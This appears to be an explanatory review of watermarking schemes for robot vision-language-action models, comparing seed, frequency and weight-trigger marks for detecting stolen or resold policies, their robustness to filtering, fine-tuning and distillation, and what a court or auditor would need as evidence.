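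| Model and tasks | Task success, unmarked → marked | Detection, unaltered actions | Detection, average over standard alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-10 | 94% → 96% | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | 57% → 53% | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 96% → 96% | 100% | 84% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 50% → 57% | 100% | 100% |

The alterations are clipping, smoothing, small random movements (jitter) and delays, which a reseller could apply to the commands before they reach the motors. Detection varied around the 84% figure, and standard smoothing alone reduced it to 69%. With 64 rollouts, detection returned to 100%.

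On π0.5 with LIBERO-10, stronger smoothing cut detection of the mark to 2% for 16 rollouts and 9% for 64. Strong jitter cut it to 5% and 17%, respectively. The robot still completed about 95% of its tasks, so the thief lost almost no performance. Liu and colleagues criticise frequency marks because a simple filter removes them, but their own mark had much the same weakness in this setting. On LingBot-VA, however, no tested alteration brought detection below 100%.

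The mark also survived most changes the owner might make to the model. After LoRA fine-tuning, 16 rollouts revealed it every time in all four settings. Converting the weights to 8-bit integers reduced detection to 94% for π0.5 on RoboTwin and had no effect elsewhere. Pruning, which sets small weights to zero, reduced detection to 56% in the same setting, but 64 rollouts were again enough to detect the mark.

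If every customer has a different key, the mark can also show whose copy the suspect is running. With 33 possible keys and 16 rollouts, the right key had the highest score every time in all four settings. Using different keys is much more practical than retraining a VLA for each customer, because changing the key doesn't change the weights.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the weights and the detector and fine-tuned the model to hide the mark. The attacker never prevented detection while keeping the robot useful. In one LingBot-VA setting, though, fine-tuning reduced the rate at which the owner could identify the right key from 99.9% to 57%, and task success from 82% to 66%.

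### Training a student on marked answers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the seed mark passes to a student trained by behaviour cloning. For π0.5, they replaced the recorded actions in the LIBERO-10 demonstrations with the marked model's outputs for the same observations. They trained a student on this data for 1,500 steps, changing only small LoRA additions to its attention layers, then ran it with ordinary random seeds. They scored its actions with the true key and 32 wrong keys, and compared the results with those of a student trained on unmarked outputs. They ran a similar test on LingBot-VA.

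The seed mark disappeared in the student models. The AUC for telling a student of the marked model from a student of the unmarked model was 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, about the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Because the reference is different in every chunk and averages zero, it hides the mark from a thief but also prevents the student from inheriting it. For example, suppose the victim moves its gripper by 3.0 + 0.5 × noise centimetres whenever it sees a certain mug, where the noise is the reference. The student learns an average movement of 3.0 cm and perhaps how much the movement varies, just as it would from unmarked answers.

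A less hidden version did pass to the students. Liu and colleagues made a table of 20, 80 or 160 fixed lists of numbers and used the robot's current state to choose which list to add to the seed. In the example, if the list for a certain state always adds 0.2 to the noise, the average movement becomes 3.1 cm, which the student can learn. The AUC for these students was between 0.74 and 0.87. However, the seeds no longer follow the normal distribution exactly, and a small table allows far fewer distinct keys.

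The paper plots the students' task success on a graph but doesn't state the rates. The rates matter because a student that often fails would be little use to a thief, and an owner would have less reason to look for it. The test also used only one training recipe for π0.5, and longer or different training might preserve more or less of the visible mark.

Amir and colleagues discuss distillation of their frequency mark but didn't test it. The example suggests that a student trained on separate pairs of observations and actions would lose that mark too, because the pattern lies in how the noise changes from one step to the next. A student that also sees earlier actions might learn some of it.

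### Which thefts each mark can reveal

The seed and frequency marks are in the software that supplies the random numbers, not in the weights. A thief who copies only the weight file and uses an ordinary random-number generator therefore runs a copy that has neither mark. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the suspect still uses the owner's sealed program, so their mark is better suited to catching a dishonest reseller than a thief who takes only the weights.

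| What the thief does | Trigger in the weights | Frequency pattern | Keyed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resells the owner's hosted or sealed service | Only if the auditor can reach the model's components | Yes, if the policy is random enough and nobody filters the actions | Yes, except after strong smoothing or jitter in one setting |
| Copies the weight file | Yes | Only if the thief also keeps the owner's noise software | Only if the thief also keeps the owner's seed software |
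| Reconstructs the weights from measurements or equations | Possibly, but untested | No | No |
| Trains a new student on the answers | Untested | Untested, and doubtful | No |

An owner could combine a trigger with a keyed seed to cover both file theft and resale, though nobody seems to have tested both on the same VLA. Neither would reliably reveal a copy trained from scratch on the model's answers, which is the only kind of theft a customer of a hosted model can commit without breaking into anything.

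A planner needs a different kind of mark because its output is text. Statistical text watermarks use a key to make some words slightly more likely than others. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) warns that changing a word that describes a spatial relation can do much more harm than changing a stylistic word. If the watermark turned "left of the box" into "right of the box", the packing robot would reach for the wrong item. A planner that returns only "pick" or "place" has almost no word choices that a watermark could safely alter.

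### What a court or an auditor would still need

The main practical difficulty is access, because the frequency pattern is the only one of these marks that an auditor can check without the suspect's cooperation or an order that compels it. To check the seed mark, the auditor needs the episode numbers as well as the observations and commands. The suspect could alter these logs before supplying them, so the auditor should run new tasks on the robot and record the data independently.

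The court would also need evidence of how often the test gives false positives. At a 1% false-positive rate, an owner who tests 50 innocent companies has about a 39% chance of accusing at least one. The actual rate can also differ from the intended one. For LingBot-VA on RoboTwin, Liu and colleagues aimed for 1% but measured 2.4% on unmarked recordings with 16 rollouts. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* recommends that developers of auditable watermarks routinely report how much this rate varies between test samples. For robots, the most useful samples would come from policies that other companies trained for the same task, ideally from the same public base model.

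A stricter threshold makes a wrong key less likely to pass. On π0.5 with LIBERO-10, one wrong key in 1,000 scored above 11.8 over 16 rollouts, while the right key averaged 38.6. Liu and colleagues tested only 1,024 wrong keys, so they used a fitted curve to estimate that thresholds of 18.3 and 23.1 would let through one wrong key in a million and one in a billion, respectively.

A dishonest owner could also record a rival's robot and then search for a key that passes the test. If one random key in 1,000 passes by chance, trying 1,000 keys gives a 63% chance that at least one passes. An honest owner can rule this out by depositing the key, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, with a third party before the dispute. The auditor then tests that key on new recordings. Liu and colleagues searched for a false key and found one that scored well on a single episode. It failed over a group of episodes,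 with a total of −1.3 compared with 39.0 for the true key.

A convincing match links the robot to the owner's marked model or service, but it doesn't prove theft, because a licensed customer's robot would carry the same mark. A separate key for each customer can show which copy leaked, but not who leaked it or whether the rival knew. The owner would still need contracts, access logs or query records to show how the rival got the model, and the rival could respond with its own dated checkpoints and training recordings. Liu and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on their method in legal settings, because its guarantees come from experiments rather than a cryptographic proof.
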